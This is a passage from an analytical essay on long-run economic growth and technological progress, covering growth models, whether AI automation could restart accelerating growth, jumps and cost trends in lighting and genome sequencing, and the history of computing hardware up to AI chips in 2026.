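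### Poor data and the industrial break

Much of this depends on population estimates for times when nobody counted people. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer's main source, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, gives populations for many countries for dates centuries before any usable records. McEvedy and Jones even defend their world total for the year 1 partly by arguing that it fits a smoothly rising curve.

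Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits at least as well. When he estimated $B$ using only the population figures up to 1700, the result fell between −0.2 and 0.5, a range consistent with plain exponential growth. He also doubts the mechanism, because much premodern growth probably came from sources other than invention.

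In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but he thinks that discarding them mostly returns us to our prior expectations. He considers continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis because it needs fewer adjustable parameters. The better data after 1500 also show growth speeding up over several centuries, which fits badly with a sudden switch between two exponentials. He also argues that if we distrust the old population figures, we should equally distrust the traditional belief in two great revolutions.

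That last point seems too strong. We have far better evidence for steam engines and factories than for the world's population in the year 1. But as the first section explained, a change in how people produced things doesn't establish that the growth rate changed. The useful test is therefore whether growth became faster for a given population.

Kremer ran nearly this test. He found no significant break in 1800 over his whole sample, but he could find one when he left out the data after 1960. He thought it plausible that research had become more productive around 1800. Roodman's results also suggest a break. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was increasingly high compared with his model's predictions, especially when he fitted the model only to earlier data. So the Industrial Revolution looks like a real trend break on top of whatever acceleration was already under way, but the data before it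 are too poor to show how large that acceleration was.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1%. Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. If bigger economies grow faster, the world economy should be growing much faster now than it did in 1960.

The continuous account explains this by the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as countries become rich. In poor societies, extra income means more surviving children, but beyond some level of income people have fewer. The average number of births per woman worldwide halved from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Ideas still raised output, but output no longer produced more people to have ideas, which ended the feedback loop. Kremer shows that his model produces this transition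 on its own once he allows birth rates to fall with income. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income rises until families become smaller.

A condition from Roodman's model shows how much the missing link matters. Let output be $A K^{\beta}$, where $K$ stands for every input that grows when people invest more output, and let each unit of research spending raise technology by an amount proportional to $A^{\theta}$. A negative $\theta$ means that ideas get harder to find. Leaving depreciation aside, growth keeps accelerating if

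$$\beta + \frac{1}{1-\theta} > 1.$$

Roodman's illustrative values give capital, population and skills an exponent of 0.3 each, and fixed natural resources the remaining 0.1. In American data for 1930 to 2015, $\theta$ appears to be about −3. If capital, population and skills all grow with output, $\beta$ is 0.9 and the sum is 1.15, so growth accelerates even though ideas get much harder to find. If only capital grows with output, $\beta$ is 0.3 and the sum is 0.55, so growth settles at a pace set by outside causes, such as population growth.

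The number of researchers kept rising after birth rates fell, because a larger share of people went into research. But if ideas get harder to find, a steady rise in research effort only keeps the growth rate constant. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to maintain the same growth rate.

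Steady growth needs no explanation in Hanson's account, because every mode grows steadily. This is an advantage over Roodman's model, in which growth since 1960 has fallen further and further below the prediction. The advantage is smaller for the version Hanson prefers, which also predicted faster growth by now. The slowdown might also end, even after several decades. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation.

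### If AI restores the loop

If AI could do research and other work, an economy could once again turn output into more researchers by building more computers. In the condition above, this would raise $\beta$ from 0.3 back towards 0.9. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* finds that ordinary growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labor very effectively.

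The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts follow trivially from a knife-edge assumption. Slightly below the threshold, growth is finite, and slightly above it, output goes to infinity. A forecast of explosive growth does depend on which side of the threshold the economy falls, so we can calculate how much AI would have to automate. With $\theta$ at −3, $\beta$ has to exceed 0.75. AI would then have to take over at least three quarters of the share that belongs to people and their skills, or 0.45 of the 0.6. Automating half of all work would make the world richer but would not restart the acceleration.

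Acceleration can also still be slow after the threshold is crossed. With the sum at 1.15, the exponent $B$ is only 0.13, and growth would take more than a century to rise from 3% to 6% a year. With Roodman's historical value of 0.55 for $B$, the same rise would take about 30 years. A much faster take-off requires AI to raise the growth rate directly as well. It might do so, because a factory can produce computers in months while a child takes two decades to become a researcher. The strength of the feedback loop within AI research is a separate question and depends on the returns to that research.

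On the continuous account, the growth rate starts rising again after a long interruption, and this requires no new paradigm beyond AI that can do the work. On Hanson's account, AI would itself be the new mode, and growth would shift to a much higher rate and stay there until the next switch. How much higher is unclear. Hanson extrapolates a hundredfold speed-up from history, but a growth model of his, quoted by a reader on his blog Overcoming Bias, has machine intelligence raising growth about tenfold, from 4.3% to 45% a year.

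Separate growth eras and a single accelerating curve might look similar at first. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to total growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. World output would seem to accelerate smoothly, even though the automated sector had been growing at a steady, very fast rate for years. Forecasters who want early warning should therefore track that sector and how much of the remaining work it can take over.

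### Prior beliefs about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about the future of AI mostly disagree about how technology has changed in the past. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, with skeptics who doubt it. Each side must decide whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. Fisher and Severini describe this last choice as a race in which progress snowballs if innovations appear faster than new bottlenecks and stagnates if bottlenecks appear faster.

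In their view, neither side can prove its answers. Kurzweil fits exponential curves to history, while Modis, his long-standing critic, fits S-curves. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but internet use in the United States has since passed 90%. Surveys of AI experts aren't neutral evidence either, because people who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to answer them.

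The dispute over world output supports much of Fisher and Severini's argument. Garfinkel and Christiano agreed that the ancient data are bad and still reached different conclusions, largely because they disagreed about which hypothesis to favor when the data can't settle the question. But Fisher and Severini go too far in placing the heavier burden of proof on those who expect acceleration. Roodman shows that steady growth also requires a special assumption, namely that some important input grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the economy.

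Prior beliefs matter so much here partly because the data on world output are so poor. The figures for most of the period are guesses, and there is hardly any measure of research effort before the twentieth century. Many individual technologies have much better records, so researchers know when a new method was introduced and can compare performance before and after it.

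## Lighting, genome sequencing and other technologies with long records

Most arguments about new methods rely on a few famous examples, such as the printing press or penicillin. Several research groups have instead collected records for dozens of technologies and analyzed them in the same way. Their findings depended heavily on how they chose the technologies. Groups that looked for sudden jumps found many, while those that gathered whatever cost data they could get mostly found steady exponential improvement.

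### The search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded in 2020) measures a jump by the years of earlier progress it equals. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new design now reaches 800. The gain equals 100 years of progress at the old pace but took five, so the new design is 95 years early. The group calls a jump large if it amounts to at least 100 years, and robust if it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

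Of 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years' progress, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend. Most progress therefore came from smaller gains, even though the group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Jumps look more important as a sign of acceleration. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace counts 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Those 14 are most of the 20 trends with a jump, whereas at most one of the 18 trends without a jump had a sharp change in growth rate. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

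Part of the association arises because jumps are measured in years of progress at the old pace. In the 1980s physicists discovered ceramic superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and then rose by 5.7. One year at the new pace equals almost 14 at the old one, so even a smooth change of pace would soon have counted as a jump. But the jump in 1987 equaled 140 years of progress at the old pace, which is too large for this effect to fully explain.

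The measure also makes jumps look bigger in technologies that improve slowly. A tenfold improvement equals 231 years of progress in a technology that gains 1% a year, but less than six years in one that gains 50% a year. A fast-moving technology can therefore change its basic method, with large practical effects, and still show no large jump by this measure.

| New method and measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress | Effect on the trend |
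|---|---|---|
| Ceramic superconductors, record temperature | 140 | Jump and faster pace |
| Jet-propelled cars, land speed | None over 10 against the long-run trend | Faster pace, from 1.8 to 164 mph a year |
| Printing press, number of books | Unclear | Faster pace, with doubling in 43 years instead of 104 |
| Nuclear weapons, energy by weight | About 7,000 | Jump |
| Optical fiber, transatlantic cable capacity | None over 10 | Continuation |

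The pace of progress can also change well after the method does. The airspeed record rose by 16 mph a year before 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 flew, and by 129 mph a year from then on. Jets had held the record for about a decade by 1956.

Steady refinement can produce a jump. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed record for carrying a load across the ocean about 350 years ahead of its trend. The Wright brothers' first airplane flew at about 30 mph in 1903, close to the speed of the best ocean liners. Aircraft got faster over the next 16 years, but this did not affect the record until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it.

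A jump does not always lead to further progress. The Egyptians built five pyramids in about a century, each taller than the last, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Some famous breakthroughs hardly appear in the data. Penicillin caused no jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths, partly because the previous drug also worked, though it was much more unpleasant to take.

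### Cost curves and Wright's law

Cost data show steadier progress. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. Each rule was given only the data up to an earlier date and used to predict later costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well.

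With $c$ for cost, $t$ for time and $x$ for cumulative production, the two rules are

$$c = c_0\,x^{-w} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = c_1\,e^{-mt}.$$

Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production is $x = x_0 e^{gt}$, Wright's law gives a cost proportional to $e^{-wgt}$, which is Moore's law with $m = wg$. For example, if cumulative production grows 25% a year and cost falls 10% a year, then cost also falls 28% with each doubling of cumulative production.

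The two rules imply different causes, however. If Wright's law describes a real effect of experience, there is a feedback loop within a method, because producers learn as they make more, and the lower costs then help them sell more. A surge in production would speed up progress without any new method, whereas under Moore's law it would make no difference. Production rarely changed pace in these data, so we can't tell from them which rule is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule made a large error, the other usually made an error of similar size in the same direction, so surges in production don't explain most of the large errors.

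Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how often a trend changes. They modeled the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with a steady drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is that year's random shock. Shocks are permanent, so they pile up. If a forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ years of data and predicts $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to

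$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The $\tau$ term comes from accumulated shocks and the $\tau^2/m$ term from error in the estimated drift. Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 test forecasts for 53 technologies, and the errors grew with the horizon in roughly this way. The forecasts also improved with longer histories, up to 16 years. This is good evidence that lasting trend breaks are uncommon over a decade or two, because if they were common, adding older data would tend to make the forecasts worse.

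A smooth curve can combine the gains from several successive methods. The price record for transistors runs from separate components to integrated circuits, and the capacity of transatlantic cables rose smoothly from 1956 to 2018 even though fiber replaced copper. Capacity might have leveled off if cables had stayed copper, so a smooth curve doesn't show that new methods were unnecessary.

A statistical model can also treat a real break as noise. Farmer and Lafond's sample includes DNA sequencing, for which they estimate that the logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.84 a year, with a typical shock of 0.83. A shock of that size would by itself more than double the cost or cut it by more than half in one year. Across the sample, the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, so forecasts for them are the least precise. The series are also short, and both Nagy and colleagues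 and Farmer and Lafond cite work on computing that found faster-than-exponential progress over longer spans.

### Rival methods and the textbook S-curve

In 2005 Sood and Tellis tested the textbook claim that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Across 14 technologies in four markets, they found that rivals sometimes overtook each other more than once. Other rivals never did, because the new technology either started ahead and stayed there or never caught up. The study also found the same standstills and sharp steps as Sood's larger study did later.

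In electric lighting, gas-discharge lamps stopped improving for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps improved substantially and took the lead again. A forecaster who mistook the plateau for the top of an S-curve would have dismissed gas discharge too early.

### The price of light

Lighting has one of the longest records of any technology because people have always wanted the same thing from it. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus (1996) estimated the price of light itself back to Babylonian times. As the radio reporters Goldstein and Kestenbaum recount, he lit a primitive oil lamp in his dining room and measured its light with a meter. His results show that a poorly chosen measure can hide a whole series of new methods. Ordinary price indexes miss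 most of the gain from more efficient sources, and Nordhaus calculated that they have overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early 1800s.

Human Progress lists his estimates of how much light each source gives for the energy it uses.

| Source | Lumens per watt | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Open fire | 0.00235 | – |
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.060 | 25 times |
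| Whale-oil candle | 0.10 | 1.7 times |
| Early town gas | 0.25 | 2.4 times |
| Filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | 11 times |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 | 5.4 times |
| Compact fluorescent, 1992 | 68.3 | 4.8 times |

Lighting efficiency rose almost 700-fold from the candle to the compact fluorescent lamp. Refinement of the filament bulb accounts for about a quarter of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The true share of refinement is higher, because the table compares the first bulb with an early gas lamp. Gas lamps had improved by the time the bulb appeared, and they kept improving afterward. According to Hannah's *The Global Supply of Lighting in 1900*, kerosene was still the most important modern source of light in 1900. Paris and London, the best-lit cities, favored gas, which a new glowing mantle had recently made much more efficient.

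Lighting efficiency also improved much faster after 1800. The think tank AIER quotes Nordhaus's estimates of 0.04% a year between the Babylonian lamp and the candles of the early nineteenth century, and 3.5% a year from 1800 to 1992. New methods arrived more often after 1800, but that can't explain the whole acceleration, because refinement of existing methods sped up too. The filament bulb improved by about 1.6% a year between 1883 and 1990. That is less than half the 3.5% average, but 40 times the rate of the earlier era, which includes gains from changes of method.

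The price of light followed a different path from the efficiency of lamps. According to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, town gas was about twice as efficient as tallow candles but cost more at first, and by 1850 it cost half as much per unit of energy. Gas thus began with a modest advantage, and much of its lead came from later price cuts. The price of light was already falling fast before anyone sold an electric bulb. By Nordhaus's figures, buying 1,000 lumen-hours took more than six hours of labor when Karl Marx was a child and 1.1 hours when he was writing *Das Kapital*. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* puts the work needed with a wood fire at 60 hours of gathering and chopping.

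The electric bulb was much more efficient than earlier lamps, but cheap electric light also required power stations and the capital to build them. According to Our World in Data, most of the fall in the price of light during the twentieth century came from cheaper electricity, while the bulb itself changed relatively little. Compact fluorescents then raised efficiency roughly fivefold. Gas lighting had mostly made the price of light fall faster, whereas these electric lamps brought jumps in efficiency.

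### The cost of sequencing a genome

DNA sequencing has a shorter record with a much sharper break. NHGRI, the US National Human Genome Research Institute, has tracked costs at the centers it funds since 2001. Its figures through October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, the method used for the first human genome, and those from January 2008 are for "next-generation" machines. The cost table in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* can be used to compare how fast costs fell before and after the switch.

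| Period | Cost per genome | Average fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 22% | 34 months |

Refinements to the old method had halved the cost of sequencing a genome slightly faster than once every two years, the pace of Moore's law. The new machines then cut costs much faster for about four years. After that, costs fell more slowly than they had before the switch. They fell only from $5,901 to $5,731 between April 2012 and October 2014, before a new generation of high-throughput machines brought them to around $1,000.

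So the change of method greatly reduced the cost over several years but did not lastingly increase the rate of decline. If the trend of 2001 to 2007 had continued, a genome would have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011, 168 times the actual cost, and about $14,000 in May 2022, 26 times the actual cost. At these rates, the cost projected from the old trend would match the actual cost around 2040. Nobody knows whether Sanger sequencing could have stayed on that trend. If it was near its limits, the new machines contributed more than this comparison suggests.

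The break came from many steps in a row, and someone applying AI Impacts' measure to each new data point would have seen almost nothing unusual. The fall between October 2007 and January 2008, for example, was worth two years of earlier progress in three months, far short of the ten-year threshold. Someone who looked only at the years 2008 to 2011 would have concluded that the new method had permanently raised the pace of progress.

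Higher spending by the institute doesn't explain it, because its sequencing budget fell slightly between 2007 and 2011, though that budget excludes what companies spent on developing the machines. The task had also become easier. From 2008 the figures assume that laboratories use an existing reference human genome to piece together the short fragments that the new machines read. Starting without one would require more sequencing. Sanger sequencing had produced that reference, so part of the new method's advantage depended on the old one. The figures also exclude most of the analysis that follows sequencing, which may not have become cheaper at the same rate.

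### Technologies that leave no record

AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps, so its results give at best an upper limit on how common they are. The cost data, by contrast, can miss jumps. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten years of data in an unchanged unit. A new method that changes the product may start a new series, and the jump between the two series is then lost. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which tended to become more expensive. Their finding that trends persist therefore applies to technologies already known to be improving.

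Failed replacements are harder to correct for. A method that never reaches the market usually leaves no cost curve, and one that never beats the old method doesn't appear on a chart of records. Many promising methods fail. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the breakthrough technologies picked by the magazine *MIT Technology Review* did poorly as forecasts, and suggests watching for components that are already improving rapidly instead. A chart of only successful replacements shows how much a new method can add once it works, but not how many attempts an industry needed to find one, or how often an industry reached the limits of its method and found no replacement.

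## Computing hardware from relays to AI chips

So far, whenever progress in one way of building computers has slowed, another has been available to replace it. Ray Kurzweil based his law of accelerating returns largely on this history. Cost records for computing go back to the nineteenth century, so we can test the law against them.

### Kurzweil's law

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of evolution. A paradigm such as shrinking transistors improves exponentially until it has used up its potential, and then another takes over. In this account, Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, the integrated circuit, which followed electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors.

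Kurzweil also claims that the growth rate increases over time. He plotted computing speed per $1,000 for 49 well-known machines of the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

He attributes this to two feedback loops. First, better computers help people design better computers. In a talk published by Edge, he recalls that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. Half a century later, designers chose some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of detail. Second, people invest more in computing as it becomes more cost-effective.

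A small model in the essay shows what each loop contributes. Let $S$ be computing speed per dollar, $W$ the stock of knowledge about building computers, and $N$ the resources that people put into computing. Kurzweil assumes that $S = aW$ and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing in use, so $dW/dt = bNS$. It follows that

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = ab\,N.$$

In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate is constant if $N$ is constant. Better tools alone therefore produce ordinary exponential growth, and all the acceleration comes from rising investment.

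The essay makes predictions that we can now check. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and a three-dimensional technology to follow. He also expected that around 2023, $1,000 would buy $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. The curve he fitted to the twentieth century implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2025.

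### Computing costs since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the computing power of 253 devices with that of a person using pencil and paper. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. By 2006, the cost of a unit had fallen by a factor of seven trillion.

Almost none of that fall came before the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five.

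Nordhaus estimated a separate rate for each decade after 1945. The table converts his logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages and adds up the gains.

| Period | Main hardware | Fall in cost per year | Time to halve | Orders of magnitude gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Clerks, mechanical calculators, relays | 0.6% | 115 years | Less than 1 |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 36% | 1.5 years | 2.0 |
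| 1955–1965 | Tubes, then transistors | 35% | 1.6 years | 1.8 |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors, then integrated circuits | 30% | 1.9 years | 1.6 |
| 1975–1985 | Integrated circuits | 19% | 3.2 years | 0.9 |
| 1985–1995 | Integrated circuits | 52% | 0.9 years | 3.2 |
| 1995–2006 | Integrated circuits | 46% | 1.1 years | 2.9 |

This record differs from Kurzweil's chart for the early period. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would be a 10,000-fold improvement, while Nordhaus's rates imply about a 12-fold improvement, nearly all of it after 1945. The choice of machines may explain part of the difference, since Kurzweil plotted famous ones and Nordhaus fitted a trend to everything he could find. Nordhaus also included operating costs. His data from before 1945 are crude, but estimates for early machines differ by at most a factor of three, which is far too little to explain the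 difference.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* found another problem, in an earlier version of the series from 2001, whose price axis seems to be off by about seven orders of magnitude compared with other sources. A constant error would not change the growth rates.

Nordhaus's decade-by-decade growth rates fit a single sharp break better than the steady acceleration in Kurzweil's law. His statistical test puts the break in 1944, although the neighboring years fit almost as well. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* could not reject the hypothesis that doubling times in information technology have been shrinking, but a century of near-stagnation followed by sixty years of rapid growth can also look like a smoothly accelerating curve.

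Progress in computing sped up and stayed fast for six decades, whereas in genome sequencing a new method cut costs enormously and then progress returned to a slower pace. A likely reason is that electronic switches have no moving parts. Inertia limits a mechanical wheel, which has to start and stop for every digit, but engineers could keep making electronic switches smaller and faster. Stored programs and wartime demand for calculations arrived in the same years, though, and the cost series can't separate their effects from those of electronics.

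Later hardware changes affected the pace much less. Costs fell about as fast in the decade when transistors replaced vacuum tubes as in the decade before. Nordhaus found only one other clear acceleration, in 1985, when the basic hardware did not change. It may have been partly a recovery from the previous ten years, which were the slowest since the war for reasons Nordhaus could not determine.

Integrated circuits entered commercial computers in the mid-1960s, so 1965 is a rough dividing line. Between 1945 and 1965, when engineers moved from relays to tubes and then to transistors, the cost of computing fell by 3.8 orders of magnitude. It fell by another 8.6 between 1965 and 2006. At least two thirds of the postwar progress, on a logarithmic scale, therefore came in the integrated-circuit era. Costs fell at about the same average rate in both periods, by 35% a year before 1965 and 38% a year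 after.

The changes of paradigm may still have been indispensable. Kurzweil says that engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Tubes could hardly have delivered the eight orders of magnitude that followed. But not every paradigm ran out before the next replaced it, as Kurzweil describes. The relay machines in Nordhaus's sample date from 1939 to 1944, and the first vacuum-tube machine dates from 1942. Vacuum tubes were faster, and they replaced relays before anyone had spent long refining them. Integrated circuits are made of transistors, so the fifth paradigm could reasonably count as a better way to manufacture the fourth.

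### How one method lasted sixty years

Chipmakers print circuits with light, a process called lithography. The finest lines that a single exposure can print have a width of about

$$d = 0.25\,\frac{\lambda}{A},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $A$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The industry moved to shorter wavelengths in several steps and reached 193 nanometers around 2000. With water between the lens and the silicon wafer, $A$ rose to 1.35 and the limit fell to 36 nanometers. Manufacturers then printed finer patterns in several passes, which cost more. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, lowered the limit for one exposure to about 10 nanometers. It entered mass production around 2019, the year by which Kurzweil expected lithography to have run its course.

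For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A transistor that switches $f$ times a second uses power

$$P = C V^2 f,$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) and $V$ the voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor $k$ and lower the voltage by the same factor, $C$ falls by $k$, $V^2$ falls by $k^2$, and the transistor can switch $k$ times as fast. Its power therefore falls by $k^2$. So does its area, and the chip gives off no more heat per square millimeter than before. With $k = 1.4$, each generation brought twice as many transistors running 40% faster, at no cost in heat.

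This stopped in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage rises steeply as the operating voltage falls, so voltages stayed near one volt. If $V$ stays fixed while everything else in Dennard's scheme continues, the heat per square millimeter doubles with each generation. To avoid this, designers mostly stopped raising the clock rate. The fastest desktop chips ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2005 and at only about 6 gigahertz twenty years later.

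Transistors kept shrinking, so manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on a chip. This helps only with work that can run in parallel. If a fraction $p$ of a task can be divided among $n$ cores, the task runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}.$$

If only 90% of a program's work can run in parallel, the program can never run more than ten times faster than it does on one core, however many cores are added. Neural networks are unusually well suited to chips with many cores, because nearly all their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of small cores can do at once. Graphics processors already divided their work among many small cores in this way.

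Changing the transistor's shape reduced the leakage. In the older flat design, the gate that switches the current sits on one side of the channel the current flows through. Around 2012 Intel began selling chips in which the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. In newer designs, which first went into production in 2022, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

These changes count as small paradigm shifts by the test in the first section, because each removed or went around a limit on the old design. Extreme ultraviolet light did this for the limit set by wavelength, parallel cores for the limit on clock rate, and fin-shaped transistors for the limit set by current leakage. But if the method is defined as printing transistors on a silicon wafer, all of them are refinements. The smooth progress of the integrated circuit was an envelope of smaller S-curves.

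This supports the view that refinement can go far, since the companies that made the small improvements also made the larger ones, working against limits they could calculate years in advance. It gives less reason to expect the larger improvements to come quickly. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took more than thirty years to reach mass production after research began in the 1980s.

The end of Dennard scaling is surprisingly hard to see in the cost data. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, asked whether slower progress in computing could explain why productivity growth weakened in many countries after the mid-2000s. After accounting for new types of chip and cloud computing, they found that the cost of computation kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. For about a decade, then, other improvements made up for the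 loss of what had been the industry's best source of gains.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Moore's law kept its pace only because the industry kept increasing its research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

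This is a direct problem for Kurzweil's model. If research effort stands for $N$, an 18-fold increase should have made progress 18 times faster, but Moore's law continued at roughly the same speed. Progress must also have become harder as chips improved. We can add this to the model as

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = ab\,N\,S^{-\beta}.$$

Density doubled about twenty times over those four decades while effort rose 18-fold. If density stands for $S$, constant growth requires a $\beta$ of about 0.2. This net figure already includes the effect of better tools. Researchers had vastly better computers by the end of the period, and these must have helped a great deal, since nobody could lay out a modern chip by hand. But the growing difficulty of the work more than canceled that help.

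Still, 0.2 is small, since it means chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. In Kurzweil's loop, computers assisted but people remained the scarce input, so research effort grew only as fast as companies could hire. If computers did the research themselves, each doubling of chip performance could double the research effort, which is several times the increase needed to keep the pace steady. Bloom and colleagues' result is therefore much stronger evidence against a loop in which machines only help human researchers than against one in which machines replace them.

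Physical work would slow even that loop. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, companies such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people, and designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. The chip then has to be manufactured. The past ratio also comes from an industry that could build new factories and test ideas on real wafers, and faster thinking doesn't speed up all of that work.

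### AI chips up to 2026

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, the performance per dollar of chips used to train and run AI models has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Epoch AI, a research institute, also calculated the performance that buyers got for the average dollar spent in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. That figure rose 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

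Performance per dollar improved in steps. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

Even the faster of these trends is slower than the halving of costs about every 1.1 years that Nordhaus found for 1995 to 2006. The comparison is loose, because he measured whole computers on standard tasks while Epoch AI uses the peak arithmetic speed of chips. Still, there is no sign of the 11-month doubling that Kurzweil's curve implies. In 2023 an Nvidia H100 cost about $30,000 and could perform $2 \times 10^{15}$ simple operations a second, or about $7 \times 10^{13}$ for $1,000, some 300 times less than Kurzweil expected. Gaming cards offered more for the money but were also well short of his figure.

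Much of the improvement in AI chips came from less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained in a talk reported by StatNano (2023) that the energy needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of their length in bits. Cutting numbers from 32 bits to 8 therefore saves about 94% of that energy. Neural networks tolerate the lost precision well because their answers depend on many numbers, and small errors mostly cancel out.

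Chips also gained tensor cores, units that multiply blocks of numbers in one step. According to Epoch AI, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic is about 13 times as fast. Shorter numbers and tensor cores together account for about half the improvement in performance since chipmakers introduced them.

Shorter numbers can't contribute much more. Common formats now have 8 or 4 bits, and two more halvings from 4 would leave a single bit. Performance per chip has grown by about 60% a year since 2015. Epoch AI calculated that without the new formats and tensor cores, 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year. If nothing replaces those sources of progress, the doubling time for a chip's performance could lengthen from about 1.5 years to 2.3.

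Packaging has become more important too. Lithography machines can print chips only up to a certain size, so Nvidia joins two large pieces of silicon in each Blackwell processor and surrounds them with stacks of fast memory. This makes the processor more powerful but also more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, so performance per dollar has risen 37-fold.

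Peak arithmetic speed doesn't measure all the gains from better memory and connections. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An AI model that writes text has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic.

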